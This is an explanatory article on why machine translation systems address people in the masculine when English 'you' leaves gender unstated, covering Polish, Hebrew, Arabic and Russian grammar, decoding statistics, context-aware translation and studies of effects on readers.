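# Gender bias in machine translation of "you": second-person pronouns and forms of address

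## How languages mark the gender of the person addressed

Gender bias in the machine translation of "you" is the common tendency of translation systems to choose forms meant for a man when the English source doesn't indicate the gender of the person addressed. It arises because some languages mark that gender where English does not. An English speaker can ask anyone "Have you seen this cat?", but a Polish speaker has to choose between *Widziałeś tego kota?* for a man and *Widziałaś tego kota?* for a woman. Szuba, Redl and de Hoop (2022) use this question in *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men* and split the verb into its parts: *widział-e-ś* is "saw", then masculine, then "you", while *widział-a-ś* has the feminine *-a-* in the middle.

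Those are the familiar versions, used with friends, relatives and children. A speaker asks an adult stranger *Czy widział pan tego kota?* if he is a man and *Czy widziała pani tego kota?* if she is a woman. Both the title and the verb mark gender. *Pan* means roughly "sir" or "gentleman" and *pani* "madam" or "lady", and the verb is in the third person, as in "Has the gentleman seen this cat?"

The addressee of a sentence is the person or people it is directed to. A form of address is any word or ending used for speaking to someone, such as a pronoun, a title like *pan* or a verb ending. English has very few left. It used to distinguish singular "thou" from plural "you", but *Yall should read this!* (2019) recounts how the two merged into "you" over the last few centuries. As a result, English no longer shows whether "you" is one person or several. The merger does not explain the gender problem,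 because "thou" did not mark gender either.

### Where the gender sits

Pronouns rarely mark the gender of the person addressed. Siewierska, in *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, classified 378 languages and found no gender in the standalone pronouns of 254. Only 20 have it in the first or second person. Semitic languages are among those that mark it in the second person. Hebrew has *ata* for a man and *at* for a woman, and Arabic has *anta* and *anti*. Spanish marks gender in the plural "you" (*vosotros*, *vosotras*) but not in the singular. Unusually, Iraqw, a language of Tanzania, marks gender in "you" (*kúung*, *kíing*) and in no other pronoun.

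Siewierska's count covers standalone pronouns but not endings, so it badly understates how often a translator has to know the addressee's gender. In Polish, the pronoun *ty* ("you") has no gender, but the verb used with it often does. In Slavic languages this happens mainly in the past tense, which developed from a participle, and participles agree in gender as adjectives do. Hindi also builds many of its tenses on participles, with similar results. In Hebrew and Arabic, the "you" ending of the verb itself marks gender. *Gender Aware Spoken Language Translation Applied to English-Arabic* (2018) relies on this, since most second-person Arabic verbs reveal the listener's gender.

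Adjectives can also mark the addressee's gender. "Are you sick?" is *Jesteś chory?* to a Polish man and *Jesteś chora?* to a Polish woman, although the verb *jesteś*, "you are", is the same for both. Nouns that describe the addressee can change too, as can vocatives, the forms for calling out to someone. *Controlling Extra-Textual Attributes about Dialogue Participants* (Vincent, Barrault and Scarton, 2022) gives the example "You lunatic!", which is *Ty wariatko!* to a woman and *Ty wariacie!* to a man. Of the languages discussed here, Hebrew marks gender most extensively. *Gender, prescriptivism, and language change* (Levon, 2012) lists nouns, adjectives, verbs, demonstratives, numerals, pronouns, prepositions and quantifiers as always or very often carrying gender. "To you" is *lekha* to a man and *lakh* to a woman, a pair that The Forward's *why god can sometimes sound female* discusses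 because a daily Jewish prayer thanks God with *lakh*.

| Language | To a man | To a woman | English | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, familiar | *Widziałeś tego kota?* | *Widziałaś tego kota?* | Have you seen this cat? | past-tense verb |
| Polish, polite | *Czy ma pan czas?* | *Czy ma pani czas?* | Do you have time? | title |
| Hebrew | *ata katavta* | *at katavt* | you wrote | pronoun and verb |
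| Arabic | *anta laʿibta* | *anti laʿibti* | you played | pronoun and verb |
| Russian, familiar | *Ty videl etu koshku?* | *Ty videla etu koshku?* | Have you seen this cat? | past-tense verb |
| Hindi, polite | *Aap kya kar rahe hain?* | *Aap kya kar rahi hain?* | What are you doing? | participle |
| Spanish | *¿Estás cansado?* | *¿Estás cansada?* | Are you tired? | adjective |
| Portuguese, polite | *O senhor viu este gato?* | *A senhora viu este gato?* | Have you seen this cat? | title |

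The same English sentence can require a translator to choose the addressee's gender in some languages but not in others. "Have you seen this cat?" requires no such choice in Spanish, where *¿Has visto este gato?* suits anyone because the participle does not change after "have". In Hindi, the verb in this sentence agrees in gender with "cat" rather than with the person addressed.

All these endings and word pairs are gender marking, meaning forms that show masculine or feminine gender. A word's gender does not always match the gender of the person it describes. Polish *tchórz* ("coward") is masculine and the Arabic word for "victim" is feminine, whatever the person's gender. Working out the addressee's gender from a text therefore requires knowing which nouns to ignore.

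### Politeness can hide gender or force it out

In Polish, the question *Masz czas?* ("Do you have time?"), asked of a friend, is the same for a man and a woman. To a stranger it becomes *Czy ma pan czas?* for a man or *Czy ma pani czas?* for a woman, so the speaker has to choose a gender to be polite. *Has madam read Wilson (2016)?* describes *ty* with a second-person verb as expressing closeness, and *pan* or *pani* with a third-person verb as expressing deference. *Pan, pani and panstwo as polite addressive expressions in the polish language* argues that *pan* and *pani* keep their value partly because they supply the gender that *ty* leaves out.

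People who correct machine translations may therefore have to work out the gender of the person addressed. The Polish style guide that the translation company Unbabel gives its editors uses the example "Are you updating your account?" The likely machine translation is the familiar *Czy aktualizujesz swoje konto?*, which fits any customer. If the client wants a formal tone, the editor has to change this to *Czy aktualizuje Pan swoje konto?* for a man or *Czy aktualizuje Pani swoje konto?* for a woman. The guide suggests checking the greeting for the customer's name to decide between them.

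Russian has no everyday equivalent of the Polish *pan* and instead uses the plural to address one person politely. Fairslator's *Why machine translation has a problem with ‘you’*, an article from the makers of a translation tool, describes this as a metaphor in which one speaks to a person as if to a group. French *vous* and Czech *vy* work the same way as Russian *vy*. Russian past-tense verbs don't mark gender in the plural, so the polite *Vy videli etu koshku?* is right for a man, a woman or a crowd, while the familiar version needs *videl* for a man or *videla* for a woman.

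Czech borrows the plural only by halves. The auxiliary verb turns plural and the participle stays singular, and the participle is the part with the gender. Hindi's polite *aap* takes plural verbs as well, but Hindi plurals keep masculine and feminine apart in most tenses. The forms of "you see" and "you saw", spoken to one person, show how differently three related languages behave:

| | Familiar present | Polite present | Familiar past | Polite past |
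|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | *widzisz* | *widzi pan / widzi pani* | *widziałeś / widziałaś* | *widział pan / widziała pani* |
| Czech | *vidíš* | *vidíte* | *viděl jsi / viděla jsi* | *viděl jste / viděla jste* |
| Russian | *vidish* | *vidite* | *videl / videla* | *videli* |

So a request for formal language is never only about tone. In Polish it adds a decision about gender in the present tense, and in Russian it removes one in the past. (It does not remove all of them: a Russian who tells a woman that she is very kind, using *vy*, will usually still put the full adjective in the feminine singular.)

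Polish, like Russian, can use a plural pronoun to address one person politely. Helmbrecht, in *Datapoint Polish / Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, reports that this pronoun, *wy*, is the polite form in all rural dialects and that members of the Polish United Workers' Party preferred it for ideological reasons. In the cities, *pan* (for a man) and *pani* (for a woman) became the standard polite forms. Their plurals are *panowie* (men), *panie* (women) and *państwo* (men and women together).

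### What the spelling hides

Hebrew and Arabic normally omit the marks for short vowels, and often only a short vowel distinguishes "you" addressed to a man from "you" addressed to a woman. *User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (2022) gives the example of the Arabic verb لعبت, "you played", which can be read as *laʿibta*, addressed to a man, or *laʿibti*, addressed to a woman. For Biblical Hebrew, Betheden Hebrew Grammar's *Gender Masculine* gives *qatalta*, "you killed", for a man, and its page on the feminine gives *qatalt* for a woman. Without vowel points, both are written קטלת. In Modern Hebrew, *katavta* and *katavt* are both spelled כתבת, and *lekha* and *lakh* are both spelled לך.

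A translator can therefore leave the addressee's gender open in some written Hebrew and Arabic sentences, but a dubbing actor or speech synthesiser has to pronounce the vowel that marks it. Other words show the gender even in writing. The Hebrew pronouns *ata* (אתה, masculine) and *at* (את, feminine) are spelled differently, as are the masculine and feminine forms of many future verbs. Adding one word can also make the gender clear. *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (2021), a collection of Arabic sentences with gender labels, classes the written sentence "I am patient like you" as ambiguous about the addressee, but labels the addressee masculine when the masculine form of "my friend" is added.

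### How writers avoid the choice

People writing a lost-cat poster in Polish most often use *Widziałeś tego kota?* ("Have you seen this cat?"), the form for a man, which Polish readers generally understand as a question to everybody. Linguists call this a masculine generic, a masculine form that people deliberately use for someone of any or unknown gender. The feminine form has no such generic use, so readers would take *Widziałaś tego kota?* on a poster as a question to women.

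Hebrew also uses the masculine for addressees of unknown gender and for mixed groups, however many women are in them (Kricheli-Katz and Regev, 2021, *The effect of language on performance*). The rule extends to the "you" that means people in general. Levon's example is "One day you realize you're a mother", which Hebrew grammar books would still put in the masculine even though it can only be about women. In about 50 hours of recorded interviews, Levon found that speakers mostly followed the rule, and that the few who used the feminine for a general "you" were normally making a point against sexism.

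The masculine generic takes no extra effort to write, which is probably why it lasts. But it disadvantages readers who are not men, and experiments in Polish and Hebrew suggest that women do not read it as neutrally as the convention assumes. It is also less acceptable when the writer is addressing a specific person. The masculine *widziałeś* is conventional on a poster but a mistake in a letter that begins "Dear Anna".

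Slash forms give both the masculine and the feminine: *Widziałeś/aś tego kota?* This is tolerable for one verb, but every other word that agrees with the addressee needs both forms too. Unbabel's guide translates "We hope that you are satisfied" as *Mamy nadzieję, że jest Pan/Pani zadowolony/zadowolona*, and a longer message soon becomes hard to read and harder to say aloud. A newer notation adds an asterisk where the two endings diverge. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (Wróblewska and Żuk, 2025) uses *ucz\*niów/ennic* for "pupils", which is compact but takes some practice.

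Wróblewska and Żuk call this kind of writing gender-inclusive, meaning that it marks all genders openly, and distinguish it from gender-neutral writing, which marks none. They judge a fully neutral Polish to be largely unnatural. That seems right for a whole text. A single sentence is another matter, and neutral phrasing is what professional translators often reach for:

- The plural *państwo* turns the question into *Czy widzieli państwo tego kota?* It suits a company writing to its customers, and Unbabel recommends it. It is stiff among friends and odd in a letter to one named person. Nor is it quite as neutral as it looks, because its verbs and adjectives take the same endings as those for a group of men: Vincent and colleagues translate "Are you blind?" with *ślepi* both for several men and, politely, for a mixed group.
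- Impersonal phrasing drops the addressee. "You can reach out to us at any time" becomes *Można się z nami skontaktować*, literally "it is possible to contact us". The information survives and the sense of speaking to someone fades.
- *Proszę* ("please") with an infinitive works for anybody, as in *Proszę zaktualizować swoje konto*, "Please update your account". It can only make a request. It cannot ask what somebody has seen.
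- A verbal noun can replace a past-tense verb, so that "once you checked the transport" becomes "after checking the transport", *po sprawdzeniu dojazdu*. The result is heavier. Szuba and colleagues found that people read these nouns more slowly than past-tense verbs, though the two differ in more than gender, and Polish has no genderless "you checked" to make a fairer comparison.
- Changing the tense sometimes helps. Polish has two ways to form the future of verbs for ongoing actions, and only one shows gender. *Będziesz dzwonił* and *będziesz dzwoniła* both mean "you will call", and *będziesz dzwonić* means the same with no gender at all.

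Even people who know these devices sometimes forget to use them. Unbabel's guide explains that both kinds of future are equally correct, but its model translation of "When you call" uses the masculine *będziesz dzwonił*. A few pages later, another model sentence uses the feminine *zapłaciłaś*, "you paid", for an equally unidentified customer. Nothing in either English sentence indicates the customer's gender.

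### Non-binary addressees

Standard Polish has few ways to address a non-binary person. Its neuter gender could in principle produce a neuter "you saw", *widziałoś*, but Szuba and colleagues explain that standard usage allows only masculine and feminine in the first and second person. Some non-binary speakers use the neuter anyway. Many prefer other solutions, perhaps because Polish speakers associate the neuter with objects, animals and children. The polite singular is the hardest case because there is no third title beside *pan* and *pani*, and a slash form covers only two genders.

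The remaining option is to avoid gendered forms by using the familiar present tense, the infinitive future, *proszę*, or the impersonal *można*. A careful writer can keep this up for a short message. Translation research has a harder problem because there is no agreed form to translate into. Vincent and colleagues left non-binary addressees out of their work on Polish, citing a lack of data and of consensus on how to express non-binary gender in the language.

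### Terms and scores

Fairslator's article separates context inside the text from context outside it. In "you know it yourself", the last word shows that "you" is one person. "You are here" has no such clue, so a translator would have to know the situation in which it was said. An ambiguity is unresolvable when the target language requires a choice that nothing in the source text settles. "Have you seen this cat?" is unresolvable for a translator working into Polish, however well they understand English. Vincent and colleagues count up to 18 Polish versions that a single English line can have when the listener's gender, the speaker's gender, the number of listeners and the level of politeness are all unknown.

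The surrounding text or facts about the speakers could resolve other ambiguities, but a sentence-level system translates each sentence without them. If one line of a script is "Good morning, Mrs Nowak" and the next is "Have you seen this cat?", the system can't use "Mrs" in the first line to work out that "you" in the second refers to a woman.

A system that then produces *widziałeś* shows a masculine default, the tendency to choose the masculine form when the source does not state the gender. A masculine generic has the same form, but a person who writes a poster in the masculine means everyone, while a system with a masculine default produces that form both for a poster and for a line spoken to Mrs Nowak.

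Two common remedies are tagging and re-inflection. A tag, which some papers call a side constraint, is an artificial word added to the input to supply a missing fact, such as "the addressee is a woman". The system learns during training how the tag affects word endings. Re-inflection changes only the gender, number or politeness of words in a finished translation.

Researchers can test whether such a remedy works by counting endings. The agreement score is the share of translations with the requested gender, number or politeness, among those that mark it. If *c* translations have the requested form and *w* have a wrong one, the score is *c* / (*c* + *w*). Suppose a researcher asks for 100 sentences addressed to a woman, and 30 come out feminine, 10 masculine and 60 with no gender. The score is 30 / 40, or 75 per cent. The 60 neutral sentences do not count, so a system does not lower its score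 by avoiding gender. The score also does not measure other aspects of translation quality.

BLEU and chrF++ are automatic scores of general translation quality that compare a machine translation with a human one, the reference. Researchers usually report both on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. BLEU is based on the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the machine translation that also occur in the reference. It takes the fourth root of the product of these four shares and applies a penalty if the translation is too short. chrF++ compares short runs of characters, single words and pairs of words, and measures both how much of the machine translation is in the reference and how much of the reference is in the machine translation.

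If the reference translation is *Widziałaś tego kota?* and the machine translation is *Widziałeś tego kota?*, three of the four single words match, counting the question mark as a word. Two of the three pairs and one of the two triples also match, but the full sequence of four does not. That mismatch would reduce the BLEU score for this sentence alone to zero, which is why researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set. chrF++ penalizes the error less because eight of the nine letters in the verb are correct. Neither score shows that the wrong letter changes the person addressed from a woman to a man.

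Both also depend on the gender used in the reference translation. If the human translator wrote the masculine *widziałeś* for a sentence that could address a man or a woman, a system that outputs the feminine *widziałaś* loses points for a correct translation. If most of the references are masculine, a system can raise its score by always using the masculine form.

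## Why a system that sees one sentence picks the masculine form

An English speaker can ask "Are you blind?" of any person or group. Polish has nine ways to ask it, depending on how many people the speaker is addressing, whether they are men or women, and how polite the speaker is being.

| Addressee | "Are you blind?" | Training lines of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| One man, familiar | *Jesteś ślepy?* | 498,700 |
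| One woman, familiar | *Jesteś ślepa?* | 273,000 |
| Several men or a mixed group, familiar | *Jesteście ślepi?* | 73,800 |
| Several women, familiar | *Jesteście ślepe?* | 9,300 |
| One man, polite | *Jest pan ślepy?* | 144,000 |
| One woman, polite | *Jest pani ślepa?* | 63,000 |
| Several men, polite | *Są panowie ślepi?* | 2,700 |
| Several women, polite | *Są panie ślepe?* | 700 |
| A mixed group, polite | *Są państwo ślepi?* | 5,700 |

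These nine versions cover ten situations. The addressee can be one man, one woman, several men, several women or a mixed group, and the speaker can address each familiarly or politely. Two of the ten situations share a version because familiar Polish uses the same words for several men as for a mixed group. The number of versions doubles when the sentence also reveals the speaker's gender. "Are you blind?" does not reveal it, but "I knew you were blind" begins with *wiedziałem* if a man is speaking and *wiedziałam* if a woman is, which gives the 18 Polish versions that Vincent and colleagues count.

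The right-hand column shows how many lines of each kind Vincent and colleagues had for training their English-to-Polish systems. The lines come from film and television subtitles and from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The researchers wrote a program to find the Polish lines whose titles or endings reveal the addressee. When they checked it against a native speaker's labels for 1,000 sentence pairs, its precision and recall were both above 99 per cent.

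Masculine lines make up 65 per cent of the familiar lines addressed to one person, 70 per cent of the polite ones, and 89 per cent of the familiar lines addressed to groups, though the last figure includes mixed groups. These comparisons between men and women are more reliable than comparisons between familiar and polite lines, because many familiar lines show no gender and so are missing from the table.

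### How a majority becomes a rule

A translation system assigns a probability to each possible translation of a sentence. Call the English sentence *s*, a Polish translation *t* and the addressee's gender *g*. Then

P(*t* | *s*) = Σ P(*g* | *s*) · P(*t* | *s*, *g*)

where the sum runs over the possible genders. For each gender, one multiplies the probability that the addressee has it, given the English sentence, by the probability of the translation if the addressee does have it. Adding up the results gives the probability of the translation. Translation systems do not carry out this sum. They learn the left-hand side directly from examples, and the right-hand side shows what those examples contribute to it.

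In the simplest case, the addressee is one friend, and the only correct translation is *Jesteś ślepy?* for a man and *Jesteś ślepa?* for a woman. With the proportions in the familiar subtitles, the probability of *Jesteś ślepy?* is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.65, and the probability of *Jesteś ślepa?* is 0.35.

A system that outputs the most likely translation will always choose the masculine *Jesteś ślepy?*, because the same sentence always gets the same probabilities. The masculine form makes up 65 per cent of the data but 100 per cent of the output, so the translation is wrong whenever the person addressed is a woman.

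The system could instead pick a translation at random according to the probabilities, a method called sampling. Then 35 per cent of its outputs would be feminine, as in the data. But the choice would not depend on who is being addressed, so the system would be right for 65 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. Its overall accuracy would be 0.65² + 0.35², or about 54.5 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for always choosing the masculine. A developer who wants the highest overall accuracy will therefore prefer the system that is wrong for every woman, even with no intention of favouring men. If the developer instead averaged the score for men with the score for women, both methods would get 50 per cent.

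Translation systems can't compare every possible translation, so many use beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the few most likely beginnings at each step. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared beam search with sampling on German-to-English translation. Sampling reproduced 35 per cent of the uses of "she" and 33 per cent of the uses of "her" in the human translations, while beam search reproduced 4 and 2 per cent. Beam search also replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did, and never replaced male pronouns with female ones.

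That gap probably exaggerates the effect of beam search. To compare the two methods at the same BLEU score, Roberts and colleagues trained the beam-search model for only a third of one pass through the data, and a barely trained model may well rely on frequent words anyway. Their results for fully trained models are more convincing. In those, beam search raised the share of whichever gender was more common in the training data. This was the masculine for translation into English and the feminine for translation into German, where *sie* is very frequent because it can mean "she", "they" or "you". So the bias is towards the frequent form, which in the Polish subtitles is the masculine.

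The system can still produce the less likely form. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) changed beam search to produce candidates with more varied gender, then reordered them using gender clues from the source sentence. This greatly improved accuracy for three language pairs without retraining. But "Are you blind?" contains no gender clue to guide the reordering.

Large language models also produce text from probabilities, one piece at a time. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, tested them with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece, so the argument about majorities applies there too. A chatbot that samples may produce *ślepy* on one attempt and *ślepa* on the next, but the user can't tell from this variation which is right.

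### Where real systems depart from the simple model

The 65 per cent is an average over many lines, while P(*g* | *s*) is specific to one sentence. "Are you pregnant?" makes a female addressee nearly certain. "Are you a nurse?" also makes one more likely, though here the system relies on a stereotype. Stereotypes can override even a stated gender. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on English sentences about people in various jobs, each with a pronoun that gave the person's gender. The best model got the Italian gender right for 76 per cent of people in stereotypical jobs but only 50 per cent of those in counter-stereotypical ones. A stereotype will sometimes produce the correct feminine form, but not for a woman who is asked "Are you an engineer?"

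The simple model also assumes that nobody addresses a woman in the masculine, but people writing for an unknown reader often do, as in Unbabel's example sentence about telephone calls. Suppose that half of addressees are women, and that 10 per cent of the lines addressed to them use this masculine generic. The masculine translation then has a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the feminine 0.45. The masculine is still more likely, so balancing the number of men and women in the data would not be enough to remove the default.

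Neutral wording suits both genders, so it gains probability from both terms of the sum. "Understand?" can be *Zrozumiałeś?* to a man, *Zrozumiałaś?* to a woman or, in the present tense, *Rozumiesz?* to either. If translators chose *Rozumiesz?* 45 per cent of the time for men and women alike, its total probability would be 0.45. With the subtitle proportions, the masculine form would have 0.65 × 0.55, or about 0.36, and the feminine about 0.19. The system would output the neutral version even though translators chose a gendered one more than half the time.

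Some translators choose neutral wording as a matter of policy. Zulip's *Polish translation style guide* tells volunteers who translate the chat program to render "unsubscribed" as the impersonal *odsubskrybowano*, not the masculine *odsubskrybowałeś*. "Are you blind?" is harder to translate neutrally because the obvious adjective is gendered. To avoid it, a system would have to choose a paraphrase, most naturally something like *Nie widzisz?* ("Can't you see?").

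The kind of text also affects how formal a translation is. Merx and colleagues looked at which level of politeness Google's Gemma 3 model used when nobody specified one. Among German translations that showed a level, 78 per cent were formal in call-centre dialogue, compared with 11 per cent in casual chat. In Spanish the figures were 56 and 3 per cent. The researchers did not test Polish, where a similar shift would be between *Jesteś ślepy?* and *Jest pan ślepy?* In the subtitle data, masculine forms are the majority at both levels of politeness.

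### Where the missing fact can be

In "Sir, are you blind?", the word "Sir" identifies the addressee as a man. A system that sees only this sentence therefore has enough information to choose the masculine form, and a feminine translation is an error.

Merx and colleagues gave Gemma 3 English sentences that state the gender of someone they mention, and counted a translation as correct only if it had a word of the right gender and none of the wrong one. An average of 59.2 per cent passed across eight languages. Repeating the person's gender in an instruction raised this to 65.2 per cent. The scoring can reject correct translations, for example by counting the article in French *le 17 mars* ("17 March") as a wrong masculine, so the improvement is more informative than either figure.

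Clues inside a sentence can also show whether "you" is one person or several. Stanovsky and Tamari (2019), in *Y'all should read this!*, trained a language model to tell the two apart. For tweets, they replaced "y'all" or "you guys" with "you" and had the model recover the plural. It was right 83 per cent of the time on tweets and 77 per cent on speeches from the European Parliament, where the correct answers came from the Spanish translations. A model trained on one kind of text scored only 56 or 57 per cent on the other, where guessing would score 50. They also found a case in which Google Translate mistranslated a plural "you" into ungrammatical Hebrew. Changing the English to "you guys" corrected both the pronoun and the verb. A user who knows the missing information can sometimes add it to the sentence.

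A document-level system translates a sentence together with its surrounding text, *c*, so it uses P(*g* | *s*, *c*) instead of P(*g* | *s*). When "Good morning, Mrs Nowak" comes just before "Are you blind?", "Mrs Nowak" makes it far more probable that "you" refers to a woman, and the most likely translation is then feminine.

In the remaining cases, only facts outside the text settle the gender. A script might open with a driver shouting "Are you blind?" at a pedestrian who never speaks and is never named. Reading more of the script doesn't help, so the system falls back on the most common form in its training data. Fairslator's article observes that good translators ask a question at this point. Film and television companies often have the answer on file. In Vincent and colleagues' example, the record for the same line lists Anne as the speaker, Mark and Colin as the addressees and the tone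 as informal, so the Polish translation must be *Jesteście ślepi?* Their later experiments passed such facts to the translation system.

### What earlier sentences add

*When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) measured how often translating one sentence at a time produces contradictions. A system translated 2,000 pairs of consecutive English subtitles into Russian this way. Annotators judged each translation alone and then judged the acceptable ones in pairs. In 140 pairs, or 7 per cent, each sentence was good by itself but the two did not fit together.

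Words such as "I" and "you", whose reference depends on the situation, caused 37 per cent of these clashes, more than any other source. Of these, 67 per cent were switches between the familiar and the polite "you", and 31 per cent were inconsistencies in the gender of the speaker or the addressee. About 16 of the 2,000 pairs therefore had a gender problem.

The number is small partly because the annotators were told to reject a pair only if no further context could make it acceptable. A translation that addresses a woman in the masculine twice in a row would pass, because somebody could have said both lines to a man. A system that always defaults to the masculine produces no contradictions, so this method badly understates how often a system gets the addressee's gender wrong.

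Voita and colleagues then built systems that used up to three earlier sentences. One read all the sentences joined together. Another translated the current sentence alone, then revised the result using the earlier sentences and their translations. Each system had to choose between two Russian versions of a passage, one with a consistent level of politeness and one in which the last sentence switched. A system without context scores exactly 50 per cent. The joined-sentence system scored 83.5 per cent and the two-step system 81.6. The joined-sentence system scored 88.8 per cent when the latest clue was in the sentence just before, but 76.4 when it was three sentences back.

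BLEU barely registered any of this. The two-step system scored 32.38 and the sentence-level one 32.40.

The test covered politeness, not gender, and Voita and colleagues left out passages with titles such as "Mr" or "officer". The remaining clue was the form of "you" in the earlier Russian sentences, so the systems had learned to keep using the form already in the translation. This helps when that form is right, but if a system addresses a woman in the masculine in the first line of a scene, it could repeat the error through the rest. Voita and colleagues also point out that neighbouring sentences often contain no clear sign of which form to use.

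Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Translation Require Context?*, looked for the words that depend most on earlier sentences, without deciding in advance what kinds of word these would be. They calculated the probability of each word in a human translation with and without context, and took the logarithm of the ratio:

log [ P(word | *s*, *c*) / P(word | *s*) ]

If "Mrs Nowak" raised the probability of *ślepa* from 0.35 to 0.90, the result would be ln(0.90 / 0.35), or about 0.94. If context does not change a word's probability, the result is 0.

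They applied this to translations of TED talks from English into 14 languages, including Arabic, Hebrew and Russian, and identified five kinds of choice that depend on context: consistent vocabulary, politeness, pronouns, verb forms and words that English leaves out. The addressee's gender is not among them, possibly because TED speakers mostly address a whole audience. On the five kinds they identified, ordinary context-aware systems were only marginally better than sentence-level ones.

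Fernandes and colleagues also checked the April 2021 versions of commercial translation services. Google's service for developers translated sentence by sentence, and early tests suggested that Amazon's and Microsoft's did too. DeepL used the surrounding text, and it did better with whole documents than with separate sentences for most of the five kinds of choice.

Language models now routinely translate whole passages, and some use earlier sentences very well. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, tested whether models could match a French pronoun to a noun in the previous sentence. If "river" is translated as the feminine *rivière*, for example, "it" must be *la*, not *le*. Given two French versions to choose from, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the right one 97 per cent of the time when prompted to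 reason step by step. NLLB-200, an older system built only for translation, scored 64 per cent.

Merx and colleagues ran a test closer to the problem of "you", because it concerned people's gender and the model had to write the translation itself. The only clue to the person's gender was in the preceding sentence. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 47.0 per cent when given the sentence alone, 67.5 per cent with the paragraph and 72.9 per cent when told the person's gender explicitly. The model used the preceding sentence, but less reliably than an explicit statement. Stronger models exist, so these figures are not an upper limit for language models.

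Merx and colleagues also had the model write a short brief from the paragraph before translating. This had helped a good deal with tone, but on gender the model scored only 60.7 per cent, worse than with the raw paragraph. They prompted the model for the setting, audience and tone, so the brief may often have left out gender.

Both tests concern people or things that the text mentions. The addressee can be harder to identify, because a name in the previous line may not be the name of the person being spoken to. If a character says "Anna is late again" and then "Are you blind?", the second line is probably not addressed to Anna. A system has to work out who is talking to whom before it can use the name.

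### Text that still comes one line at a time

Subtitles are short, and a translation system may handle each one separately. *Context-Aware Subtitle Translation on CPU* (2026) describes a system that translates one on-screen subtitle at a time, with up to three others as context. About a third of its 1,820 test subtitles had one to three English words, so they were no longer than "Are you blind?" Three neighbouring subtitles may cover only a few seconds of conversation, and the last "sir" or "madam" could easily be further away.

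The film contains more information than its subtitles. *Hermes the Polyglot* (2026) describes a subtitling system that labels each line with its speaker, partly by comparing voices, because this helps it translate personal pronouns. In a scene with two people, knowing who is speaking also reveals who is listening, but the listener is harder to identify in a crowded scene.

This problem is worse in software interfaces, where text consists of separate strings, such as a button label or a one-line message. Weblate, a platform for translating software, shows human translators screenshots and neighbouring strings to help them see where a string belongs. A machine translation system that receives only the string lacks this context. In August 2026, Pomykała was still warning developers that results for strings such as "3 items selected" are much less predictable than for full sentences. The warning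 appears in *Why machine translation breaks UI strings (and how to fix it)*, an article from a company that sells translation software.

More context would make many of these strings clearer, but it would rarely show the gender of "you", because the same message goes to every user and nothing elsewhere in the interface shows who is reading it. Android Developers' *Personalize your app's UI with grammatical gender* notes that many gendered languages have traditionally used the masculine when the user's gender is unknown. Since version 14, Android has let developers supply different versions of a message for the grammatical gender used to address the user. Somebody still has to provide the feminine version, because a system that returns one translation per string will not produce it.

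## What being addressed in the wrong gender does to readers

A Polish or Israeli woman who gets a message in the masculine will almost always understand it, so any harm has to come from something else, such as slower reading, less effort on a task, or the work of correcting the text. Three studies looked for the first two effects. Two used Hebrew test questions, and one timed people as they read Polish. People wrote all the sentences in these studies, so the results apply to machine translation only if readers react to the gendered ending itself, regardless of who or what produced it.

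### A maths test in two versions

Kricheli-Katz and Regev gave 963 Israeli adults six maths questions from old university entrance exams. The participants came from a survey company's panel, took the test online at home and had no time limit. About half got instructions with the verb "answer" in the masculine singular, and the rest got the feminine singular. The main results cover the 759 participants born in Israel. Their average scores, out of 100, were:

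| | Masculine version | Feminine version |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 54.5 | 59.5 |
| Men | 70.1 | 64.0 |

When everyone is addressed in the masculine, as is usual in Hebrew, women score 15.6 points lower than men. When women are addressed in the feminine and men in the masculine, the gap is 10.6 points, about a third smaller.

The p-value of a difference is the probability of getting one at least that large by chance if the form of address had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The men's difference was significant (p = 0.032), but the women's was not (p = 0.059, or 0.066 in a regression that adjusted for age, education, income and politics). The feminine version raised women's scores by about 12 points relative to men's, which is significant. So the experiment is better evidence that a matching form helps than that the feminine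 helps women in particular.

Women who read the feminine version spent 1.18 minutes longer on the test, which took a little over six minutes on average. Men who read it spent 1.44 minutes less. Kricheli-Katz and Regev treat time as a measure of effort. This is plausible because people who took longer tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.24. Men may also have had a different reason for doing badly in the feminine. Israeli women meet both forms in online surveys, but hardly anybody addresses a man in the feminine, so the feminine form may have distracted the men.

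After the test, participants rated their agreement with the statement "science is for men" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.03 after the masculine version and 4.84 after the feminine. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.007), and the researchers found no sign that it differed between women and men. A reaction-time test of unconscious associations between gender and science showed no effect.

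If the wording caused these differences, they should be weaker in people who learned Hebrew later and are less sensitive to its endings. Kricheli-Katz and Regev checked this by adding the immigrants to the analysis. With each extra year of age at arrival, the feminine wording's benefit to women relative to men shrank by 1.1 points (p = 0.083). Most of that change came from the men, though, as the same regression implies that women's own gain fell by only about 0.4 points per year of age at arrival.

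The published article describes the assignment to the two versions as random. In an earlier draft, *Do Gendered Languages Fail Women in Math?*, Kricheli Katz and Regev explain that a technical difficulty made them assign people by recruitment wave. Everyone in the first wave read the form that matched their gender, and everyone in the second read the other form. If the people in the first wave happened to be better at maths, both sexes would appear to do better with the matching form, even if the wording had no effect.

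The researchers reply that each wave was nationally representative and that the two were balanced. But women were 10.6 points behind men in the first wave and 9.5 points behind in the second, so the reduction of a third depends entirely on comparing people from different waves. The effect was weaker among later learners, which is slight evidence that a difference between the waves doesn't explain it. Such a difference is also less likely to have affected the ratings of "science is for men", because the readers of each version came from both waves.

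### Tasks where women expect to do well

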